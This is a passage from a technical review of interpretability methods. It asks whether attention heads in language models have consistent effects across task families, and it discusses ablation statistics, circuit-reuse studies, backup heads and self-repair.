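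With more than two families, it is simpler to set the margin on the between-family standard deviation (SD), and the CV helps to choose it. Suppose a head's true effects across families follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and SD $\tau$, so the CV is $\tau/\mu$. The effect reverses in families more than $\mu$, or 1/CV SDs, below the mean, and it falls below half the mean in families more than 0.5/CV SDs below. The normal distribution then gives the share of families in each group.

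| CV | Families where the effect reverses | Families with less than half the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | almost none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 31% | 40% |

An experimenter who would accept less than half the average effect in one family out of six can set the limit at a CV of 0.5. A limit of 1 would allow the effect to reverse in one family out of six, which is too many to call even its direction general. The CV should be calculated from the between-family SD, not the raw SD of the measured effects. These shares assume that effects are normally distributed across families. A head that matters for every task with numbers and no others would instead have two clusters of effects, and it is better to describe the clusters in that case.

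Heads A and B have a mean effect of 0.40, so a CV limit of 0.5 corresponds to an SD of 0.20. The 95 percent interval for A's between-family SD runs from 0 to 0.11, below the limit, so A passes. B's interval runs from 0.07 to 0.80, which includes the limit, so B is undecided. C's interval starts at 0.22, above the limit, so C fails. C's own mean is 0.05, which would give a stricter limit of 0.025.

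A passed partly by luck. With standard errors of 0.10, a head with exactly the same true effect in all four families would pass this test only 22 percent of the time. Halving the standard errors would raise that to 70 percent. With the current standard errors, it would be fair to call A's effects similar by this test, provided the paper also reports that no pair of families passed the pairwise test.

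### What four families can settle

If the direction of a head's effect were a coin toss in each family, all four families would still agree one time in eight. The table shows how the limits change as more families are tested. The interval for the SD ignores measurement error, so real intervals are wider. The last column gives the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of all families in which the effect reverses, when it has the same direction in every family tested.

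| Families tested | Chance that random directions all agree | 95 percent interval for the SD, as a multiple of the estimate | Share of families that could still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 53% |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 39% |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 26% |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 14% |

The last column comes from this calculation. If the effect reversed in 53 percent of families, four families chosen at random would all show the usual direction with probability 0.47⁴, or about 5 percent. Any smaller share of reversals would make this agreement more likely, so the data can't exclude it. This uncertainty is about untested families and doesn't weaken the findings for the four tested.

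The same uncertainty affects the CV. B's estimated between-family SD is 0.19, which gives a CV of about 0.5 and suggests that the effect reverses in 2 percent of families. The share of reversed effects is practically zero at the lower end of the interval for the SD and 31 percent at the upper end. A paper that reported only the 2 percent would badly mislead readers about how much four families can show. Other studies had found components that several tasks share, but Li and colleagues rightly warn against presuming that components will or won't carry over to a new setting.

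### Differences between families and between templates

If a head's effect changes as much from one wording to the next as from facts to arithmetic, the task family explains little of the variation. In the largest model Makou and colleagues tested, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, while circuits from the same band averaged 0.385. Across the five models, the gap between the two averages was 0.013 to 0.032, or 0.5 to 1.6 times the SD between repeated extractions. A study without repeated extractions from the same band would have attributed nearly all of the difference between circuits to word frequency.

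They also checked that their method could find a real difference by training small transformers on an artificial task in which a cue determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuits differed in both structure and function.

For a single head, the same method compares the between-family SD with the SD across templates within a family. If each family has five templates, a standard error of 0.10 corresponds to an SD of about 0.22 across templates. Head B has a between-family SD of 0.19, so family accounts for about 42 percent of the variance in a single template's effect. The estimated share is 77 percent for C and zero for A. B's effect depends slightly more on wording than on family, so saying only that B is weaker on commonsense would leave out more than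 half of the variation.

Head A's effect holds across families only on average. If the effects are normally distributed, about 4 percent of wordings would show a reversed effect, and 19 percent would show less than half the average effect. Someone who tested the head on one sentence from each family could easily find a family where it seemed to have no effect.

Differences between datasets can also be mistaken for differences between task families. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much induction heads overlap with the heads that matter for each task. The overlap seemed to depend on the kind of task, but the pattern varied across models and datasets. If a component's effect differs as much between a study's two arithmetic datasets as it does between arithmetic and factual tasks, the study does not support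 a claim about arithmetic.

### Verdicts and wording for the three heads

Applying these rules to the three heads gives the following verdicts, with a control band for each family as in the reporting table below.

| Claim | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters in every family | Holds | Undecided on commonsense | Undecided on commonsense |
| Same direction in every family | Holds | Undecided on commonsense | Fails on arithmetic |
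| Similar size in every family | Holds, with little to spare | Undecided | Fails |

A paper's wording should match these verdicts. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If changing certain activations changes how often the model refuses, the experiment supports a claim about refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the activations are the refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new ways of tricking the model into answering. Huang ranks causal claims from weak to strong: correlation, decodability (an activation contains some information), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. Huang places the five heads in GPT-2 small at the third level, an intervention effect, because the evidence that they matter especially for copying was inconsistent.

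| Head | Wording that goes too far | Wording that the data support |
|---|---|---|
| A | "A is a general reasoning head." | "Removing A lowered the right answer's lead by 0.35 to 0.45 nats in all four families, more than removing matched heads." |
| B | "B matters across tasks, with an average effect of 0.40 nats." | "Removing B lowered the right answer's lead by 0.40 to 0.60 nats on facts, arithmetic and dates. The commonsense result was inconclusive." |
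| C | "C has almost no effect overall." | "Removing C hurt performance on facts and dates and improved it on arithmetic. It may also have improved commonsense." |

The supported wording for C omits its average effect of 0.05 because no family has an effect close to that. The wording for B mentions the inconclusive family because leaving it out would make the claim appear to have passed all three tests.

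### What to report

A results table needs one row per family, including families that the model can't handle. The example is for head B and uses invented values for the intact model and the control bands.

| Family | Intact model's logit difference | Effect in nats (95% interval) | Share of baseline lost | Control band | Does the head matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.0 | 0.60 (0.40 to 0.80) | 15% | −0.04 to 0.12 | Yes |
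| Arithmetic | 2.5 | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) | 20% | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Dates and times | 2.0 | 0.40 (0.20 to 0.60) | 20% | −0.05 to 0.08 | Yes |
| Commonsense | 1.0 | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) | 10% | −0.06 to 0.14 | Undecided |

A family that failed the baseline gate, or that served to select the head, keeps its row with a note saying so.

Below the rows, the paper should give the between-family SD (0.19, interval 0.07 to 0.80), the SD across templates (0.22), and the prediction interval for a new family (−0.55 to 1.35). It should also state the number of templates and items per family, the ablation method, and the margin within which effects count as similar in size.

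The experimenter should set the margin before measuring any effects, and then show whether the verdict depends on it. With a margin of 0.10 instead of 0.20, head A's similarity across task families becomes undecided, because the interval for its between-family SD extends to 0.11. B is undecided at both margins, and C fails at both.

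## What studies have found when they tested the same heads on several tasks

Several research groups have removed the same heads on more than one task, or checked whether a circuit found on one task works on another. Some report heads that serve a single skill, and others report heads that serve many. Much of this disagreement is explained by the very different ways the groups chose their heads and tasks.

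### Five heads for one skill

The strongest evidence of specialisation comes from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, which looked for the heads behind four skills in six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The skills were solving grade-school maths problems, writing short programs, producing swear words, and rhyming. Removing heads one at a time is slow when a model has 1,024 of them, so the study zeroed a small random group of heads, recorded the model's performance, and repeated this 100 or 200 times per skill. A regression that assumes most heads contribute nothing then estimated how much of the performance loss each head caused. The study then zeroed the five heads with the largest estimates together and ran the full benchmarks. The table gives the range of losses over the six models, in percentage points.

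| Skill used to find the heads | Loss on that skill | Average loss on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Short programs | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

The general benchmarks test commonsense, reading, school science and exam knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, intervening on the five chosen heads lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 40.6 points, compared with an average of 6.0 points for five random heads.

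The maths heads also mattered on a second dataset. Removing the five heads found on plain arithmetic lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 37.2 points, nearly as much as removing the five found on the problems themselves, although the two sets shared only two heads. Removing only the two shared heads lowered accuracy by about 35 points. Earlier researchers had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second, so they may be better described as reading the operands than as doing maths.

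The small losses on the general benchmarks partly reflect how the five heads were chosen. The search sometimes returned heads whose removal hurt many tasks, and the study excluded these before choosing the five, so the remaining heads were bound to look more specialised than the full list. The result still shows that a skill can depend heavily on a few heads that matter little for the general benchmarks. It doesn't show that the most important heads for maths are specialised, and in the 8-billion-parameter model they are not.

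The study reports standard deviations over three seeds. Each seed changes the sample of questions used to find the heads, so it can also change which heads are found. In the same model, a search with 100 random groups recovered on average only a third of the five heads that one-at-a-time removal ranked highest. The standard deviations were 6.8 points for maths in this model and as much as 30 for swearing in one of the Qwen models. They measure how reproducible the search is, not how much the effect of any particular head varies.

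### Universal heads

The study calls the heads it set aside "universal heads". It found them in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, nearly always in the first two layers, and measured the loss from removing each one alone. The table lists these losses, in points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Head | Maths | Programs | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
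|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 29 | 81.3 | 63.4 | −0.3 | 37.9 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | 81.2 | 40.9 | 8.0 | 25.8 |
| Layer 0, head 31 | 5.8 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 13.2 |

On two maths benchmarks, removing either universal head in layer 1 lowered accuracy by about 81 points, while removing all five "maths heads" lowered it by about 50. Without head 29 of layer 1, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems, and it answered every question in one programming benchmark with the same function for testing prime numbers. The head seems to support coherent output in general, so it would be wrong to describe it as a head for any of these skills.

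"Universal" is also too strong a word, because removing head 29 left swearing and rhyming almost unchanged. If we treat the four columns as families, the raw coefficient of variation (CV) of each head's effect is between 0.8 and 1.1, well above the limit of 0.5 used earlier for effects of similar size. These CVs are rough because accuracy cannot fall below zero. The intact model solves 78.5 percent of the maths problems, so a loss of 81 points averaged over two maths benchmarks leaves it close to zero.

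The smaller Llama models contained a different kind of shared head. Removing one such head lowered accuracy to about 25 percent, the chance level with four options, on both a broad exam benchmark and a benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge. This hardly affected the average of three other benchmarks. The two exams have nearly the same layout, and the study suggests that the head handles this format. An experimenter who used only the two exams would probably have called it a knowledge head. The 8-billion-parameter model had no such head, so even within one family, whether a model has a head for exam questions depends on its size.

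### Heads that similar tasks share

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), an early test of reuse, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was the Mary-and-John sentences. In the other, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. To trace which heads affect which others, the study used path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it feeds one chosen later component.

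One study kept the top 2 percent of heads at each stage of the tracing, which gave circuits of 29 and 28 heads for the two tasks. The circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random sets of 29 and 28 heads drawn from the model's 384 would share about two. The shared heads include the ones that copy the answer from the prompt, although their order of importance differs between the tasks.

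Three heads outside the overlap stop the model from repeating the wrong name in the Mary-and-John sentences. They were also active on the coloured objects, but did slight harm there, since replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 percent. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the Mary-and-John sentences, accuracy on the coloured objects rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. The later heads responded to the adjusted signal as the Mary-and-John circuit predicts, which is better evidence of reuse than the overlap.

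The tasks limit how far this result extends. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, so chance was 33 percent, and its accuracy of 49.6 percent would fall below a 70 percent minimum. Merullo and colleagues also picked the second task because they suspected it needed a similar process of finding a matching item and copying it. They note that the circuit for the war sentences, which other researchers had described in GPT-2 small, has essentially no overlap with the Mary-and-John circuit.

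Successor heads are a candidate for broader reuse. A successor head turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 3 into 4. Xu reports that Gould and colleagues (2024) found heads of this kind in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and several other models. A head that did this for both weekdays and numbers would be reused across the temporal and arithmetic task families.

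Xu looked for successor heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In each model, Xu took the five heads that best matched the expected attention pattern, a strong focus on the current item, and mean-ablated them together. Xu did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the losses in accuracy on series of days, months, ordinals and numbers.

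| Model | Five successor candidates | Ten random sets (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | 81 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE | 2 | 21.3 ± 31.7 |

Removing the candidate successor heads did more damage than removing the average random set of heads only in Pythia and OLMo, and the gap was at most 1.3 standard deviations. All five OLMo candidates are in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads is destructive. The top Pythia candidate gave 91 percent of its attention to the previous token and 7 percent to the current one, so it doesn't fit the description of a successor head.

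The experiment also pooled all four kinds of series. Few of the prompts concern days or months, so a head that worked only on ordinals and numbers could still cause a large drop. Showing that one head handles both calendar and counting series would require measuring its effect on each kind of series separately.

The evidence that tasks share heads is better for heads that retrieve information from a long document. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, wrote eight fact-extraction tasks based on the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. In each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the retrieval heads for one task, removed the top ones, and measured accuracy on all eight. Accuracy also fell broadly on the other tasks in the same model. Putting the heads' original outputs back restored a substantial part of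 the lost log-probability, and in some cases nearly all of it. Restoring the outputs of random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads in the same layers did not.

All eight tasks involve finding a fact in the same kind of document, so the result concerns generality within one task family. It provides little evidence about recalling facts not in the prompt, such as the capital of Japan.

Across the three models, the damage from removing a given task's heads in one model barely predicted the damage from removing the same task's heads in another. After controlling for the number of heads removed, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was between 0.02 and 0.15. The tasks that collapsed were more consistent across models, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59, which suggests that some tasks are fragile whichever model performs them. A large effect in one family may therefore reflect the family's fragility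 more than the head's role, so each family needs its own controls.

Li and colleagues tested a bigger change of wording. Their symbolic prompts contain long runs of the letters B and C and ask for one of two words. Neither word is correct, and they measured how the model's preference shifted as the number of Bs changed. In Pythia-410M, they chose eight heads using only the symbolic prompts that ask for "yes" or "no". They then zeroed those heads on a task in plain English. In this task, 16 short reports each support one of two states, such as open or closed, and the model has to say whether one state has more support than the other.

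The intact model answered 77.2 percent of the worded questions correctly. Removing the eight transferred heads lowered this by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Removing eight heads chosen on the worded task itself lowered it by 15.2 points, so the transferred heads had a little over half that effect. Neither set was chosen using the states or the separately written paraphrases in this test. With more states and wordings, the loss was 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

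The heads depended much more on the answer words. Li and colleagues selected heads with the answers "various" and "successful" and then tested them on other pairs. When the answers were "yes" and "no", zeroing those heads removed 77 percent of the effect of the letter counts, compared with 81 percent for newly selected heads. With "cat" and "dog", the original heads accounted for 38 percent and newly selected heads for 64 percent. A larger test combined 256 pairs of answer words with four ways of ordering the letters, and a fixed set of heads met the study's standards for removing and restoring the effect in only 6 percent of the 1,024 combinations. Changing from letters to English sentences did less harm than these results might suggest, possibly because the answers stayed "yes" and "no".

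### One group of heads on four tasks

Xu also directly tested a fixed group, the previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Xu identified them in each model by their attention pattern alone, without using any of the four tasks, and then mean-ablated the whole group on each task. The table gives the change in accuracy in points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMoE |
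|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | −82 | +26 |
| Later year (the war sentences) | 0 | −6 |
| Next item in a series | −28 | −58 |
| Which city a named person lives in, as stated in the prompt | −6 | −38 |

In Pythia, the group is essential for one task and irrelevant to another. In OLMoE, removing it hurts three tasks and helps the fourth. The raw CVs are 1.3 and 1.9, so the size of the effect varies widely across the four tasks. An experimenter who tested OLMoE only on the series and the cities would have reported a general effect of about 50 points.

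The 26-point gain may be misleading, because OLMoE's errors on the Mary-and-John sentences are mostly function words and punctuation, and removing the heads may simply have made those less likely. Xu gives an example of the opposite problem in OLMo, where heads that affect the model's predictions would have looked irrelevant from accuracy alone. Removing the five heads that attend most to the starting year lowered the logit difference on the war sentences by 1.98, but accuracy by only 0.6 points.

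Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same most important group of heads at a comparable effect size. This standard is hard to meet, because effect sizes almost always differ. In OLMoE, the previous-token heads are the most important group on three of the four tasks, which is considerable reuse. The study also doesn't show whether wording affects the results, because Xu kept each task's sentence frame fixed and the ten seeds changed only which random heads served as controls.

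Research on function vectors, the summed outputs of a few influential heads, gives more evidence that findings from one model may not carry over to another. The method assumes that a handful of heads supports many tasks. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and a related method on up to 36 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translations. They tried adding the vector at every layer, but performance still varied widely between models. They conclude that the methods rely on flawed assumptions about how far internal mechanisms generalise.

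This is only indirect evidence about the heads, because a vector can fail to steer a model even if the same heads support all 11 tasks. For example, the heads' outputs might work only in combination with other activations. Still, this evidence is a good reason not to assume that other models have a set of shared heads just because one or two models do.

### When a head's role depends on the other heads

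Removing a head shows what it contributes while all the other heads are working. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) also examined the network with many combinations of heads turned down. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusted all the gates together to make the right answers as likely as possible, without changing the model's weights. They continued the adjustment in two separate runs, one with a slight pressure to open the gates and one with a slight pressure to close them.

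A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, "interfering" if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the pressure. Nam and colleagues classified heads this way for syntax, commonsense and mathematical reasoning in four Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating the fitting with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of heads that were facilitating.

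| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7 to 1.5% | 68 to 73% |
| Commonsense | 3.0 to 18.7% | 57 to 75% |
| Maths | 18.3 to 38.3% | 74 to 81% |

Across all the models, 25.6 percent of heads counted as facilitating for syntax. If every fit had picked the same heads, the share appearing in all ten fits and the share appearing in at least one would both be about 26 percent. If each fit had picked a quarter of the heads at random, almost none would have appeared in all ten and about 95 percent would have appeared at least once. The syntax results are closer to the random pattern. The maths results are more consistent, and a sizeable group of heads appeared in every fit.

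Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. This doesn't invalidate ordinary ablation results, which measure the effect of removing a head while all the others are intact. But finding that a head's removal lowers commonsense accuracy in the intact model doesn't justify saying that the head "does commonsense reasoning", which would wrongly suggest that the model can't manage without it.

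### Circuits for language and arithmetic

Comparing whole circuits raises a related problem, because two circuits can share few connections and still partly perform each other's tasks. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) looked for circuits for ten tasks in five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task. Each circuit consisted of the top 2.5 percent of connections by estimated effect.

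For most pairs of tasks, the circuits overlapped little. To see whether a circuit also worked on other tasks, Kisako and colleagues kept its connections intact and patched in corrupted activations everywhere else. The table gives the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores that each circuit recovered in Llama-3.1-8B. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

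| Circuit found on | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out a formula | Verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Spelling out a formula | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Naming a category | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

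The circuits for sums in numerals and sums in words are nearly interchangeable, so the arithmetic circuit does not depend much on how the problem is written. Kisako and colleagues also conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. In the table, the circuit for sums recovers almost nothing when the model has to name a category ("roses, and other" → "flower"), which supports this conclusion. The support is weaker in the other direction, because the category circuit recovers 0.34 on sums, 59 percent of what the sum circuit achieves.

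Some of this sharing may reflect the fixed size of the circuits. Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words requires no calculation, yet the circuit for it recovers 0.41 on sums. When Kisako and colleagues limited circuits in Qwen3-8B to the size their own task required, the spelling circuits transferred less. The larger circuits had probably included connections that spelling didn't need.

Scoring only the first token of the answer exaggerated the transfer too. One task asked which part of a formula to calculate first, for example "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". In Qwen3-8B, the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and categories recovered between 0.31 and 0.35 on this task, compared with 0.57 for the task's own circuit. When the researchers scored the whole answer, these language circuits did worse, leaving little evidence of a shared mechanism.

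The smaller models also struggled with one of the arithmetic tasks, sums in words. Gemma-2-2B solved 41 percent of them and Qwen3-1.7B solved 45 percent, so circuits for that task in those models are weak evidence of how a model adds. Kisako and colleagues report results for each model but not how they vary over repeated samples of prompts, so small differences between cells are hard to interpret.

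### One head, a group or a circuit

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they address different questions. Suppose a model has two heads, X and Y, and either one alone can give the right answer its full 2-nat lead on factual prompts, so the second adds nothing while the first is working. Suppose also that only X supplies the lead on sums.

| Test | Facts | Sums | Apparent conclusion |
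|---|---|---|---|
| Remove X | Loss of 0 | Loss of 2 | X is an arithmetic head |
| Remove Y | Loss of 0 | Loss of 0 | Y does nothing |
| Remove X and Y | Loss of 2 | Loss of 2 | The pair matters equally for both |
| Find the smallest circuit that works | X alone or Y alone | X alone | The two circuits are identical or have nothing in common |

All the measurements in the table are correct, and the errors are only in the last column. Removing one head doesn't account for what its backup can do, and removing a group doesn't show which of its heads matters. When two heads are equally good, a search for the smallest circuit keeps only one, and a trivial detail of the method may determine which.

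Xu's results include cases where the effects of removing heads do not add up. In Pythia, removing five heads that attend to the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing five that attend to the wrong name lowered it by 33. If the effects added up, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. It fell by 53, and the model then preferred the wrong name on average. Evidently, when only one group was removed, the other partly compensated.

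Removing several heads together can also have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. When asked which city a person lives in, Pythia got 49 percent right. Removing any one of five heads raised this by 13 to 23 points, which adds up to at least 65, but removing all five raised it by only 37. Xu describes the group effect as approximately the sum of the individual ones, but these figures don't support that. In OLMo, removing five heads chosen by the same rule lowered accuracy by 27 points, although removing one of them alone raised it by 13.

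The method of selecting heads also matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* compared two ways of choosing five heads to remove from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Measuring every head once and removing the top five lowered performance on swearing by 59.9 points. Remeasuring the remaining heads after each removal lowered it by 87.5 points, probably because this method can find backup heads that become important only after the main heads are gone. The second method took 5,120 runs of the benchmark, compared with 1,024 for the first.

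Removing heads tests whether they are necessary, while keeping them and removing most others tests whether they are sufficient. The same study found that a model performed poorly when it kept its task heads but lost most of the others. The five maths heads are necessary for good performance but far from sufficient. A circuit comparison like Kisako and colleagues' tests how much a set of connections can do when the rest of the network isn't working normally.

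The main test of a claim about one head should be removing that head alone in every task family. If the effect is small in one family, the experimenter should also remove the head together with likely backup heads before concluding that the model doesn't use it for that family. Circuit comparisons can suggest which heads to test, but they can't replace either measurement.

### How much of the four families the studies cover

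The table sorts the studies by the task families that they tested and the kind of variation that they reported.

| Study | Families covered | Variation reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* | Arithmetic; facts and commonsense only as checks for side effects | Standard deviation over three seeds that change the questions used to find the heads |
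| Merullo and colleagues | None of the four (copying from the prompt) | Standard deviation over three draws of control heads |
| Xu | Temporal in part (days, months and years), mixed with counting | Standard deviation over ten draws of control heads |
| Anand and colleagues | Facts found in a document | Agreement between three models |
| Li and colleagues | None of the four (weighing reports) | New paraphrases; separate results for three models |
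| Nam and colleagues | Arithmetic (as part of maths) and commonsense | Share of heads that keep their role over ten fits |
| Kisako and colleagues | Arithmetic | Separate results for five models and several circuit sizes |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Facts | Spread over up to 36 models |

None of these studies covers all four families, let alone with both paraphrases and seeds. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* comes closest to covering all four. It tested maths heads on commonsense and exam questions but included no temporal task. Li and colleagues tested new paraphrases, but of a task outside the four families. Most of the reported spreads are across control heads, repeated searches or models, so they don't measure how much one head's effect varies between families.

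Temporal knowledge has been tested the least. Quirke screened heads on five families of computation, which include dates and clock times but not factual recall or commonsense.

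## Whether the same effect means the same function

Removing a head can do similar damage in all four families even if the head only supports something every task needs, such as the overall scale of the activations. A head that does the same job in every family can also have very unequal effects, because other components compensate for its loss more in some families than in others.

### How other components hide a head's contribution

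In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. They first multiplied a layer's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, which gives the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

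Removing a layer also disturbs the layers after it, so the logit should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, but for most prompts and layers it fell by less. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every later layer's direct contribution before and after the removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it by less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the loss and the response explained 92 percent of the variance. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network,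 but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and uneven. For the same head, the rest of the model made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so the model sometimes did better without the head.

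Part of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no components after it,

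$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2 percent change in scale hides nearly two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication.

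Neurons that normally oppose the head account for another part. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The measured effect is therefore smaller than the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over its function.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved those neurons in steps from their normal value to their value for the opposite answer, and at each step measured what 81 later directions (neurons and similar small parts of the network) contributed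 to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed along a straight line, which is not what we would expect from a dormant backup that switches on when something breaks. Most of the 68 pushed against the main neurons' signal.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response that Ahmad and colleagues audited, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because of their link to words for truth and falsity and ran the main experiments on a single task, so they haven't shown that all self-repair works this way. Their argument implies that the same ablation can release more opposition in one family than in another, because replacing an activation with zeros or with an average changes it by a different amount on every prompt.

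Some heads do take over when others are removed. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the right name to the end of the Mary-and-John sentences. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, changes by only 0.28 when all three are removed, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

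One test for backup heads measures each remaining head's effect in the intact model and again with the three main heads removed, then looks for heads whose effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the test instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the growth depends on which heads are missing.

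Compensation is unlikely to be equal across task families. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers in roughly the first two thirds of the network partly cancel the output of the layer just before them, even without intervention. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer cancel it more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, cancellation was most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, many of which had more than 11 cancelling pairs of layers per token, and least frequent at common words such as "sustainability", which had fewer than 8. They studied whole layers, but if the output of single heads is cancelled in the same way, removing a head may reduce performance less on sums and dates than on sentences about landmarks.

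The table shows what this could do to an invented head that adds exactly 1.0 to the right answer's lead in every family.

| | Facts | Arithmetic | Dates and times | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's own contribution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share that the rest of the model restores | 30% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| Measured effect | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The measured effects have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.32, for a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.53. With a CV limit of 0.5, the head would fail the test for effects of similar size, although it contributes the same amount everywhere.

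### When a head supports something that every task needs

The rescaling formula also shows that removing a head can reduce the logit difference in every family even if the head doesn't help choose any answer. Suppose a head's output cancels part of the residual stream. Removing the head makes the stream larger, and if $S/S'$ is 0.9, every logit difference shrinks by 10 percent. Families with baselines of 4.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0 would lose 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. All four would lose the same share of their baseline, which looks like excellent evidence of persistence.

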